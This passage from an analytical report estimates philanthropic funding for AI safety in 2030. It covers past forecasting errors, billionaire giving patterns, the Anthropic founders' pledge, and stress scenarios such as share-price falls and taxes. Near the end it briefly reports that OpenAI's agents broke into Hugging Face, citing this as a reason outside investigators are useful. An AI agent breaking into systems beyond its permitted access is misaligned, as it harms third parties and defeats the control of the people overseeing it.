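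Todd also cited two forecasts from Metaculus, a site where users predict future events. The first was that Moskovitz and Tuna would give over $1 billion a year by 2030, which has probably already happened. They gave about $0.8 billion in 2025, and Coefficient's total has since more than doubled. The second was a 50% chance that another donor on the scale of their foundation would appear within five years, by mid-2026. By then Anthropic's founders had pledged several times Moskovitz's wealth, but the company had not yet gone public, so whether the forecast came true depends on whether pledges count.

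### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund had the shortest life of any large funder in this record. It launched in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including the safe development of AI. According to the launch text in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund planned to grant at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion.

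Estimates of what it granted before it closed in November differ:

- EA Forum's *Future Fund* gives around $100 million.
- Rise Together Ventures cites $132 million from the fund's own website.
- NunoSempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, cites a Forbes figure of $160 million by September for the whole FTX Foundation, and guesses that 50–80% of it went to long-term causes. That would be $80–128 million.

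The fund therefore roughly met its minimum, but only if one counts grants it had promised. Its leaders resigned that November and warned that they would be unable to honour "many committed grants", according to Fortune (2022). Recipients who had already been paid faced clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's creditors recover money it gave away. Rise Together Ventures considered clawbacks extremely likely for grants received in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, and Transformer refers to clawbacks of Future Fund grants after the collapse. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply to it instead, so it took on part of the cost.

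Rise Together Ventures also described the $1 billion as a commitment and calculated that effective altruism was $868 million short. But in the launch text, $1 billion was the most the fund could spend. The same mistake is easy to make with current plans, such as Macroscopic's "up to" $100 million in the 2026 totals.

### Open Philanthropy's plans and the 2022 market fall

Open Philanthropy's forecast for 2021 was too low. Karnofsky and Berger, its two chief executives, report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that it expected to recommend over $200 million in grants and recommended over $400 million. Most of the difference came from an increase in support for GiveWell's charities from $100 million to $300 million. Karnofsky and Berger then aimed to double the 2021 total in 2022 and triple it by 2025.

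The stock market fell soon afterwards. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy's available assets were down about 40%, and it reduced that year's planned support for GiveWell's charities (Berger and Favaloro 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*). By the end of the year it had missed its target for total grants and no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025. In 2023 Berger and Oehlsen announced $300 million for GiveWell's charities over three years, which returned annual support to its 2020 level.

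Growth then stalled. Coefficient Giving reports that its total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, which implies that it gave only about $0.7 billion in 2024, little more than in 2022. Open Philanthropy probably reached its $800 million goal for 2022 three years late, and it passed its $1.2 billion goal for 2025 one year late. The 2025 total includes over $200 million from other donors, and without that money it was about a third below the 2022 plan.

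Open Philanthropy's hiring went better than its grantmaking. It planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and had hired 38 by the next annual review.

Press and forum discussions often linked the cuts to the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Open Philanthropy blamed the wider market, and Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, said that Meta was a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some people seemed to assume. Public estimates of their wealth were also unreliable. In November 2022 Moskovitz wrote that Bloomberg's figure was close but left out about $3 billion in foundation assets, and that Forbes's figure was about half of Bloomberg's. A forecast based on Forbes's figure would therefore have started from less than half of the actual total.

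The cuts did not affect all causes equally. Berger and Favaloro explain that Open Philanthropy ranks grants by how much good each dollar does and funds those above a minimum. When its assets fall, it raises that minimum. Many of GiveWell's opportunities, such as distributing more bednets, are close to the minimum, so a small change can exclude a lot of them. Research grants vary more in value, and most are well above or well below the minimum.

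The same logic should partly protect AI safety grants, which mostly pay for research and policy work. Open Philanthropy's spending on long-term risks, including AI, grew in 2022 while its assets shrank. But a donor who funds only AI safety would lack this protection, because it would have no other grants, such as those for bednets, to cut first.

### What GiveWell learned from its forecast

GiveWell works on global health, but its forecasts are useful here because it depended on the same main donor as AI safety, Open Philanthropy, and later compared its predictions with the results. Its 2021 target of $1 billion a year by 2025 assumed $500 million from Open Philanthropy and about $450 million from other donors.

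GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. If Open Philanthropy gave the $100 million it had planned for that year, other donors gave about $516 million, more than GiveWell had assumed. Open Philanthropy's change of plans would then account for the whole shortfall.

GiveWell also took time to pass the money on, directing $427 million to programmes in the same year, 69% of what it raised. It had said in 2023 that it might hold back some funds to avoid lowering its standards one year and raising them the next. A forecast of money raised can therefore be right even if charities receive much less that year.

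GiveWell admitted in 2023 that its original forecast, a single number with no range, had not sufficiently accounted for uncertainty. Its new forecast for 2025 gave a 50% chance of $400–800 million, with roughly equal chances of a result above or below that range. The actual result was near the middle of the range.

GiveWell's forecast for 2024 was less successful. According to *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors*, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $307 million, less than GiveWell's 25th-percentile estimate. GiveWell had expected only a 25% chance that their donations would fall below that estimate.

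### Forecasts that were too low

The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge roughly tripled within a year. Transformer had said that its $37.8 billion figure depended on Anthropic's valuation, so anyone who used it as a forecast was assuming that the valuation would stay the same.

These low estimates concern assets. The most striking low forecast of grants is the $175 million planned for GiveWell's charities in 2026. It proved too low partly because Coefficient Giving raised the amount, expecting much more philanthropic funding in future. Nobody yet knows whether that expectation is right.

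AI safety funders have also given more than they predicted. Besides Coefficient's near-tripling, the Survival and Flourishing Fund exceeded its planned $20–40 million for 2026. It would have stayed within that range without Moskovitz's $29 million, so the forecast missed because of a single donor, as GiveWell's did.

### How billionaires have kept their pledges

More than 240 billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge since 2010, promising to give away at least half of their wealth by the time they die. A signer who has given very little so far may still keep the promise, so the pledge is almost useless for predicting grants in a particular year.

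In *How America's Most Generous Philanthropists Are Giving Big*, a report from Bridgespan, a consultancy that advises philanthropists, Sakaue, Lewis-LaMonica and colleagues (2024) analysed giving by the 25 Americans whom Forbes ranked as the most generous. Fifteen had signalled that they intended to give away all or nearly all of their wealth, but the 25 together had given away 16% of their current wealth. Almost half had given more than 20%, including three who had given more than 50%.

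The 16% figure understates some donors' generosity. If someone gives away $5 billion of a $10 billion fortune and the rest then grows to $20 billion, they have given only 25% of their current wealth by this measure. But the study also starts from the most generous donors, so typical billionaires will have given a smaller share.

Most fortunes grow faster than their owners give them away. American families with over $500 million gave 1.2–1.3% of their assets to charity in 2023, while shares in large US companies had returned an average of over 9% a year for two decades. At those rates, a fortune would double in a little over nine years, even after donations. Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly also estimates 1.2%, but his figure may come from the same analysis, so it may not be independent evidence.

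Donors can also keep a pledge but change who benefits. In July 2024 Warren Buffett said his remaining fortune, then about $143 billion, would go to a charitable trust run by his children instead of to the Gates Foundation. Charities lost nothing overall, but a projection of the Gates Foundation's future income would have been badly wrong. AI safety could lose expected money in the same way even if every Anthropic founder gives the full 80%.

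Some donors do give everything away on schedule. Sakaue and colleagues found 52 US foundations that had decided since 2000 to spend all their assets or had already done so. Of these, 60% had finished, taking a median of ten years. But the foundations' median size when they decided was $63 million, and the founders' pledge is almost 1,800 times as large. Among the 50 largest US foundations, only the Gates Foundation had publicly committed to spending all its assets.

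The same study cites a median payout rate of 9% for donor-advised funds, well below the 20–25% average that Ransohoff uses. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but the median supports the 10% payout assumed for Anthropic's employees in the middle case for 2030.

### How far Anthropic's founders resemble these donors

FTX is the most famous comparison but probably the least useful, because Anthropic has real products and revenue, and its shares now trade publicly. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, creditors would not claw back donations of legitimately earned shares. Grants that research groups had already received should therefore be much safer than the Future Fund's were.

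The case of Moskovitz and Tuna in 2022 is a closer match. They had earned their wealth legitimately and could sell much of it, but its value fell by almost half within a year. A stock market listing makes shares easier to sell, but it doesn't make their price more stable.

Their early giving also shows how slowly a new fortune can turn into grants. Facebook listed in 2012, but in 2014–15 Open Philanthropy was granting about $30 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours, or 0.4% of Moskovitz's $8 billion fortune. Grants reached $200–300 million a year by 2017, and Open Philanthropy then deliberately kept them level for several years while it reviewed its results and hired staff.

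Anthropic will have been listed for three years in November 2029. If its founders' holdings are valued at the listing price, they are worth $140 billion. If the founders then gave away 0.4% of that a year, all causes together would receive about $0.5 billion in 2030. The middle case assumes $5.6 billion. Existing grantmaking organisations should help the founders give more than that 0.4%, but the middle case needs them to give away a share of their wealth each year about ten times as large as Moskovitz and Tuna did.

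People who study philanthropy are more confident that the founders will give than that they will do so soon. David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy expects them to follow through "eventually". Transformer notes that billionaires rarely turned to charity until long after their companies went public, although Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg both started around the time Facebook did. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, trusts Anthropic's employees to mostly honour their pledges. Émile Torres, another critic, points out that some leading figures in the movement have drifted away from their original values.

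### Recurring errors and how to correct them

**Treating assets as grants.** Todd estimated that effective altruism's assets had grown by 37% a year since 2015 and its grants by 21%. At those rates, assets would have reached about $160 billion by 2025, while grants would have risen from $420 million in 2020 to $1.1 billion, close to what Coefficient alone directed. Forecasters should start from recent grants and check whether donors have ever managed an increase like the one they predict.

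Even growth in grants can be a poor basis for forecasts when a field is very small. AI safety funding rose from about $9 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached $3.5 billion in 2025, about six times the actual total.

Assuming that prices will hold is risky because they can change a lot within a year. Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value in 2022, and Anthropic's share price roughly tripled between early 2026 and the listing. Prices have four years to change before 2030, so a projection for that year should at least be tested with share prices at half and double their current level.

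Open Philanthropy underestimated how long its 2022 goals would take and met them one to three years late, although it already had money, staff and a decade of experience. Anthropic's founders have less experience of giving and far more money. If their donations are similarly delayed, the level of funding projected for 2030 might not arrive until 2031–2033. In that case, a projection for 2030 should use a lower payout rate.

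A forecast should include a version without its largest donor, because that donor's decisions can outweigh everyone else's. GiveWell's total for 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's for 2026 both depended on Moskovitz and Tuna, who contributed much less than expected to GiveWell's total and much more than expected to the Fund's.

GiveWell's successful 2023 forecast for 2025 gave a range whose top was twice its bottom, and GiveWell put only a 50% chance on the result falling within it. GiveWell was forecasting less than three years ahead and had a long fundraising record. A forecast of AI safety funding in 2030 should therefore give a range rather than a single number, and for the same 50% chance, the top of that range should be at least twice the bottom.

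## What could cut the funding, and by how much

If AI share prices fell by half, the middle case for 2030 would drop from $4.2 billion to between $2.6 billion and $2.9 billion. Funding would fall below its 2026 level only if share prices fell much further or several smaller setbacks happened at once. A fall in share prices could cause some of the other setbacks, so a combination is more likely than it may seem.

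For this comparison, the 2026 level is about $2.05 billion, made up of $1.85 billion from philanthropists, according to Manifund's tally, and roughly $0.2 billion from governments. The middle case also includes the government money. Without the four least certain rows in Manifund's tally, the 2026 level is about $1.4 billion.

### A fall in AI share prices

According to CNA, Anthropic's shares fell 36% in six days, from a high of $115.10 on the day of the listing to $73.85. They then gained 65% in eight days.

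The whole technology sector was falling when Anthropic listed. The Nasdaq had lost more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors doubted that spending on AI, which some estimates put above $1 trillion for the year, would pay off quickly enough. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) also mentions political obstacles to new data centres and a leadership crisis at Nvidia. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) adds that rising interest rates made borrowing for those data centres more expensive.

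Part of the recovery may have had little to do with Anthropic's prospects. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that the index company MSCI would add the stock to its global indexes on 30 November. Funds that track those indexes have to buy the stocks in them.

At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, so its shares could fall a long way even while the business grows. If sales doubled by 2030 but investors paid only 10 times sales, the shares would lose half their value. If sales stayed flat and investors paid 8 times sales, the shares would lose 80%. Flat sales look unlikely, since half-year revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion in a year, but falls of this size have happened before. The Nasdaq lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and Meta lost about three-quarters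 of its value in little more than a year before recovering.

The middle case assumes that Anthropic's donors give away a fixed percentage of their assets each year, so their grants fall as fast as the share price.

| Fall in both companies' value | Anthropic share price | AI safety grants from Anthropic donors | Total if the OpenAI Foundation keeps its pace | Total if it cuts in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
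| None | $83.00 | $2.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 50% | $41.50 | $1.2 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 80% | $16.60 | $0.5 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion |

The OpenAI Foundation could keep spending at the same rate because it committed a sum in dollars. After an 80% fall in value, its stake would still be worth about $60 billion, and spending $2.5 billion a year would use about 4% of that. Anthropic's founders would find it harder, because to keep giving $5.6 billion a year to all causes after the same fall, they would have to raise their payout rate from 5% to 25%.

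A lower starting price would also reduce the total. At half the 3 December close, or about $60.50 a share, the 2030 total would be $3.5 billion if the OpenAI Foundation kept its pace.

Donors can't take back money they have put in a donor-advised fund, but the fund can still shrink if it holds shares and their price falls. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives 100,000 shares worth $83 each. If the charity that runs the account sells them at once, it has $8.3 million to grant, whatever happens to Anthropic. If it keeps the shares and the price falls by 80%, it has $1.66 million, and the donor has no duty to make up the difference.

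Selling early could therefore protect a good part of the funding. In the middle case, employee donations and the company's matching donations provide $1.3 billion for AI safety in 2030. An 80% fall in the share price would reduce that to about $0.3 billion, or to about $0.8 billion if the accounts had already sold half of the shares at $83.

### Founders who delay or change their minds

The founders can revoke their pledge at any time. If all seven gave nothing, the 2030 total would fall to $3.0 billion. If only one dropped out, it would fall by about $160 million, assuming equal shares.

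A delay in the founders' giving would reduce 2030 funding almost as much as a broken promise. If they gave at Moskovitz and Tuna's early pace, about 0.4% of a fortune each year, they would supply only about $0.1 billion for AI safety, and the total would be $3.2 billion. Founders who had only delayed could still give the money in later years.

The founders have little reason to keep their shares for the voting power. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder can give away up to 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the controlling share votes. Their interest in charity also predates the company. The Associated Press reports that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalls that as doctoral students he and Dario Amodei discussed which charities do the most good. But in the same article Benjamin Soskis,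 a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

If employees dropped a fifth of their pledges and the match shrank with them, AI safety would lose about $0.26 billion in 2030.

### Donors who prefer other causes

The middle case assumes that a fifth of what Anthropic donors give goes to AI safety. If a tenth did, the 2030 total would be $2.9 billion, the same as if Anthropic's share price halved.

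The 20% figure may be too high for the founders. Sataua traces the pledge to a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences. The danger he named was extreme concentration of wealth. Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press in May that she expected the company's success to bring more support for disease research and for sharing prosperity around the world, Boston 25 News reported. Neither statement gives AI safety as the purpose of the money, though neither rules out large gifts to it. If the founders gave 5% to AI safety while employees stayed at 20%, the total would be $3.3 billion.

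Other charities can also spend a windfall more easily. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, so its main practical limits are things like whether recipients have mobile phones. According to the Associated Press report on the listing, GiveDirectly has already secured investment to supply many more phones. AI safety groups would have to find senior researchers and managers before they could spend a very large sum, so a donor in a hurry could give it to GiveDirectly instead.

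### A smaller budget at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient supplies about $675 million of the funding in the middle case. If its giving returned to the 2025 level of about $350 million, the total would fall to $3.8 billion. If it stopped funding AI safety, the total would be $3.5 billion.

The direct loss is small compared with the loss from a fall in Anthropic's shares, but Coefficient also employs many of the field's grantmakers. Berger expects part of the new AI money to follow the lead of organisations like his. If Coefficient shrank and cut staff, new donors would lose advisers when they needed them, and some of the $2.4 billion from Anthropic's donors would probably arrive later.

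Coefficient could cut back because new donors had arrived and its money mattered less, in which case the cut would have little effect on the field. It could also cut back because a market fall had shrunk Good Ventures' assets, as one did in 2022, but then the new donors would probably be giving less too.

### Taxes and political pressure

The most drastic proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont published in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, which they would pay in stock. Sanders estimates that the resulting public fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026).

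The tax would affect charities by diluting their shares. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) explains that companies would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half. A company with 18 billion shares would issue another 18 billion, so each existing share would represent half as much of the company.

Under the Sanders bill the Treasury would pay nothing, unlike buyers in an ordinary share sale. In November, Anthropic sold its underwriters an extra 147 million shares at $83 each, so existing holders owned a slightly smaller part of a company with about $12 billion more in cash (Anthropic, 2026).

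The effect on AI safety funding would be the same as that of a 50% fall in prices, leaving $2.6–2.9 billion in 2030. Funding could be even lower if the government's new role on company boards deterred investors.

The bill has little chance of passing in this form before 2029. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Donald Trump could veto a new version until he leaves office. A president and Congress elected in 2028 could pass one in time to affect 2030. Smaller versions are more plausible, since Trump has mused about a public stake in AI companies and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. If the Treasury took 10% of each company in the same way, Anthropic's donors would give AI safety about $0.24 billion less.

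Taxes on foundations would reduce funding much less. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the tax on investment income from 1.39% to 10% for private foundations with at least $5 billion in assets, but the Senate removed the increase. In June 2026, Cohn reported in *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats* that the administration was considering new taxes on foundations, whose assets had reached nearly $2 trillion.

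Anthropic's founders paid almost nothing for their shares, so a private foundation that sold them would owe the tax on nearly the whole sale price. A rate of 10% instead of 1.39% would take about nine cents more of each dollar. If all the founders used private foundations, that would reduce AI safety funding in 2030 by about $0.1 billion. The founders could avoid the tax by giving through donor-advised funds. The OpenAI Foundation does not appear to be a private foundation, so it probably would not owe the tax.

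Congress also slightly reduced the tax deduction for rich donors in 2025. Those in the top bracket now save at most 35 cents in income tax for each dollar they give, down from 37. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the public subsidy for the richest donors is up to 73 cents per dollar, including other tax benefits, so losing two cents is unlikely to change many decisions.

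The effect of political pressure is harder to estimate in dollars. Collins and colleagues, who want stricter rules for philanthropy, say the largest donors already "exercise caution and deference towards the president's politics". A foundation that wanted to avoid attention could drop policy work and keep funding technical research. Pressure on AI companies can also reduce what donors have to give. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after a dispute over military use of its models, and any lost business would reduce the value of donors' Anthropic shares.

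### Why the setbacks could come together

About $3.1 billion of the $4.2 billion in the middle case, or 74%, depends on shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies sell similar products to the same customers and buy chips from some of the same suppliers. For every 10% that both companies lose in value, total AI safety funding falls by 6–7%.

TNW concludes more broadly that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Its main example is Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood depends on grants, and the next large wave of grant money consists of AI shares. A crash in those shares would therefore cut the budget for checking AI systems just when the case for checking them had become stronger.

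After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, probably until 2027, according to WGCU. The attack showed why outside investigators were useful, but it also delayed a share sale that could pay for more of them. Regulation can also reduce funding, so safety groups that win stricter rules may make their own donors poorer. *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading* (Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha) lists the Democratic sweep in the November midterm elections among investors' worries, because they expect it to change the rules for AI.

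TNW's example fits the present less well, because it is mainly the funding projected for 2030 that depends on AI valuations. Coefficient funded its $36.6 million grant to Redwood mostly from a Facebook fortune. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, the only large sum in the 2026 tally that clearly comes from an AI company's stock, is 14% of the philanthropic total. The true percentage is higher if Anthropic employees are behind Longview's growth or if Moskovitz and Tuna's former Anthropic stake already funds grants.

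Donors with other sources of wealth offer some protection, though less than one might hope:

- Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, and its parent company Meta is now a large AI developer itself. On 20 November, when Anthropic was trading about 10% lower, Nvidia fell about 6% and Meta almost 3%. One day proves little, but a long AI slump would probably hurt Meta too.
- Cryptocurrency has moved the other way at least once. On 3 December, Anthropic reached a record while Bitcoin lost 13.65% in 24 hours, according to a headline beside 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, which comes from cryptocurrency, is too small to make up for much.
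- Governments sometimes spend more after an incident, as Britain did in October, but their $0.2 billion would have to grow many times over to replace the Anthropic money.

Investigations like Redwood's also cost little compared with the field's total budget. Even if both companies lost 80% of their value, about $1.7 billion would be available in 2030, enough for more than 40 grants the size of Redwood's. Donors could protect this work by cutting other research instead.

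### Money that safety groups may not want

Critics of the expected windfall argue that even if every pledge is kept, wealth from Anthropic will favour technical research, which the company can use, over groups that want to slow or stop AI development. Anthropic's employees share colleagues, sources of information, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so thousands of separate decisions could easily favour the same kinds of work without any instructions from Anthropic. Groups that hope for grants may then choose topics less likely to put off these donors, even if nobody asks them to.

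The same problem arises when a drug company funds the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work. On this view, the main question is whether a safety group could afford to lose its donors' funding if it published a finding that seriously hurt them.

One reply is that Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves, and some may fund the company's critics. Another is that technical research could be the best use of the money anyway, and a community that funds what it believes in isn't necessarily corrupt. Berger, whose organisation may advise many of the new donors, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

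Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, which Canelakes describes as an advocate of AI safeguards. These gifts are a counterexample to the claim that Anthropic's money never supports regulation, but they don't help groups that want to halt the company's work.

Donors can influence the field whatever the source of their wealth. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could have feelings, and organisations connected with the rationalist community. Many groups that relied on it for most of their budgets had few other funders to turn to. More donors would normally reduce this problem, but if the new donors all come from one company, they could replace one dominant source of funding with another.

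One critic suggested testing whether money from Anthropic shares exceeds 40% of nonprofit AI safety funding within five years. In the middle case, that money supplies 62% of philanthropic funding in 2030. If the shares were worth half their listing price, it would still supply about 44%.

Some groups will refuse the money. METR turns down donations from AI companies and their executives, so it won't directly receive any of the executives' share of the windfall. A group that rejected all money from Anthropic shares would also have to ask where each Coefficient grant came from, because outsiders don't know which nonprofit received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake.

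If donors intended a quarter of the $3.1 billion from AI-company shares for groups that could not accept it, and did not redirect it, the 2030 total would fall to $3.4 billion. Most donors would probably find another recipient, so the total would stay about the same but more of it would go to technical research. Groups that refuse AI-company money could still compete for the $0.9 billion from established funders. That is more than all philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, so the difficulty for these groups would be persuading those funders, not a shortage of money in the field.

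### Single and combined shocks

In the table, any fall in share prices applies to both companies, and the OpenAI Foundation cuts its spending in proportion. "Founders delay" means the founders give at Moskovitz and Tuna's early pace.

| What happens | AI safety funding in 2030 | Difference from the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|
| Middle case | $4.2 billion | +$2.1 billion |
| 10% tax on large foundations' investment income | $4.1 billion | +$2.0 billion |
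| Coefficient returns to its 2025 level | $3.8 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| A quarter of AI-company money finds no acceptable recipient | $3.4 billion | +$1.3 billion |
| Founders delay | $3.2 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| Founders revoke the whole pledge | $3.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Anthropic donors give 10% to AI safety instead of 20% | $2.9 billion | +$0.9 billion |
| Share prices fall by 50%, or the Sanders tax becomes law | $2.6 billion | +$0.6 billion |
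| Share prices fall by 80% | $1.7 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| Prices fall by 50% and founders delay | $2.1 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| Prices fall by 50% and Anthropic donors give 10% to AI safety | $2.0 billion | about zero |
| Prices fall by 50%, founders delay and Coefficient returns to its 2025 level | $1.8 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| Prices fall by 80%, founders give nothing, employees give 10% to AI safety and Coefficient returns to its 2025 level | $1.0 billion | −$1.0 billion |

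An 80% fall in share prices is the only single shock that would take funding below its 2026 level. A 50% fall combined with founders donating slowly and a smaller Coefficient budget would do the same, and each of the three has a precedent in Moskovitz and Tuna's history.

The likelihood of that combination depends on how closely its three parts are connected. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 in 4 chance. If they were unrelated, the chance of all three would be 1 in 64. If a fall in prices raised the chance of each of the other two to 1 in 2, it would be 1 in 16. The second case seems closer to reality, since founders who have just lost half their wealth may prefer to wait for a recovery, and the same market could shrink Good Ventures' assets.
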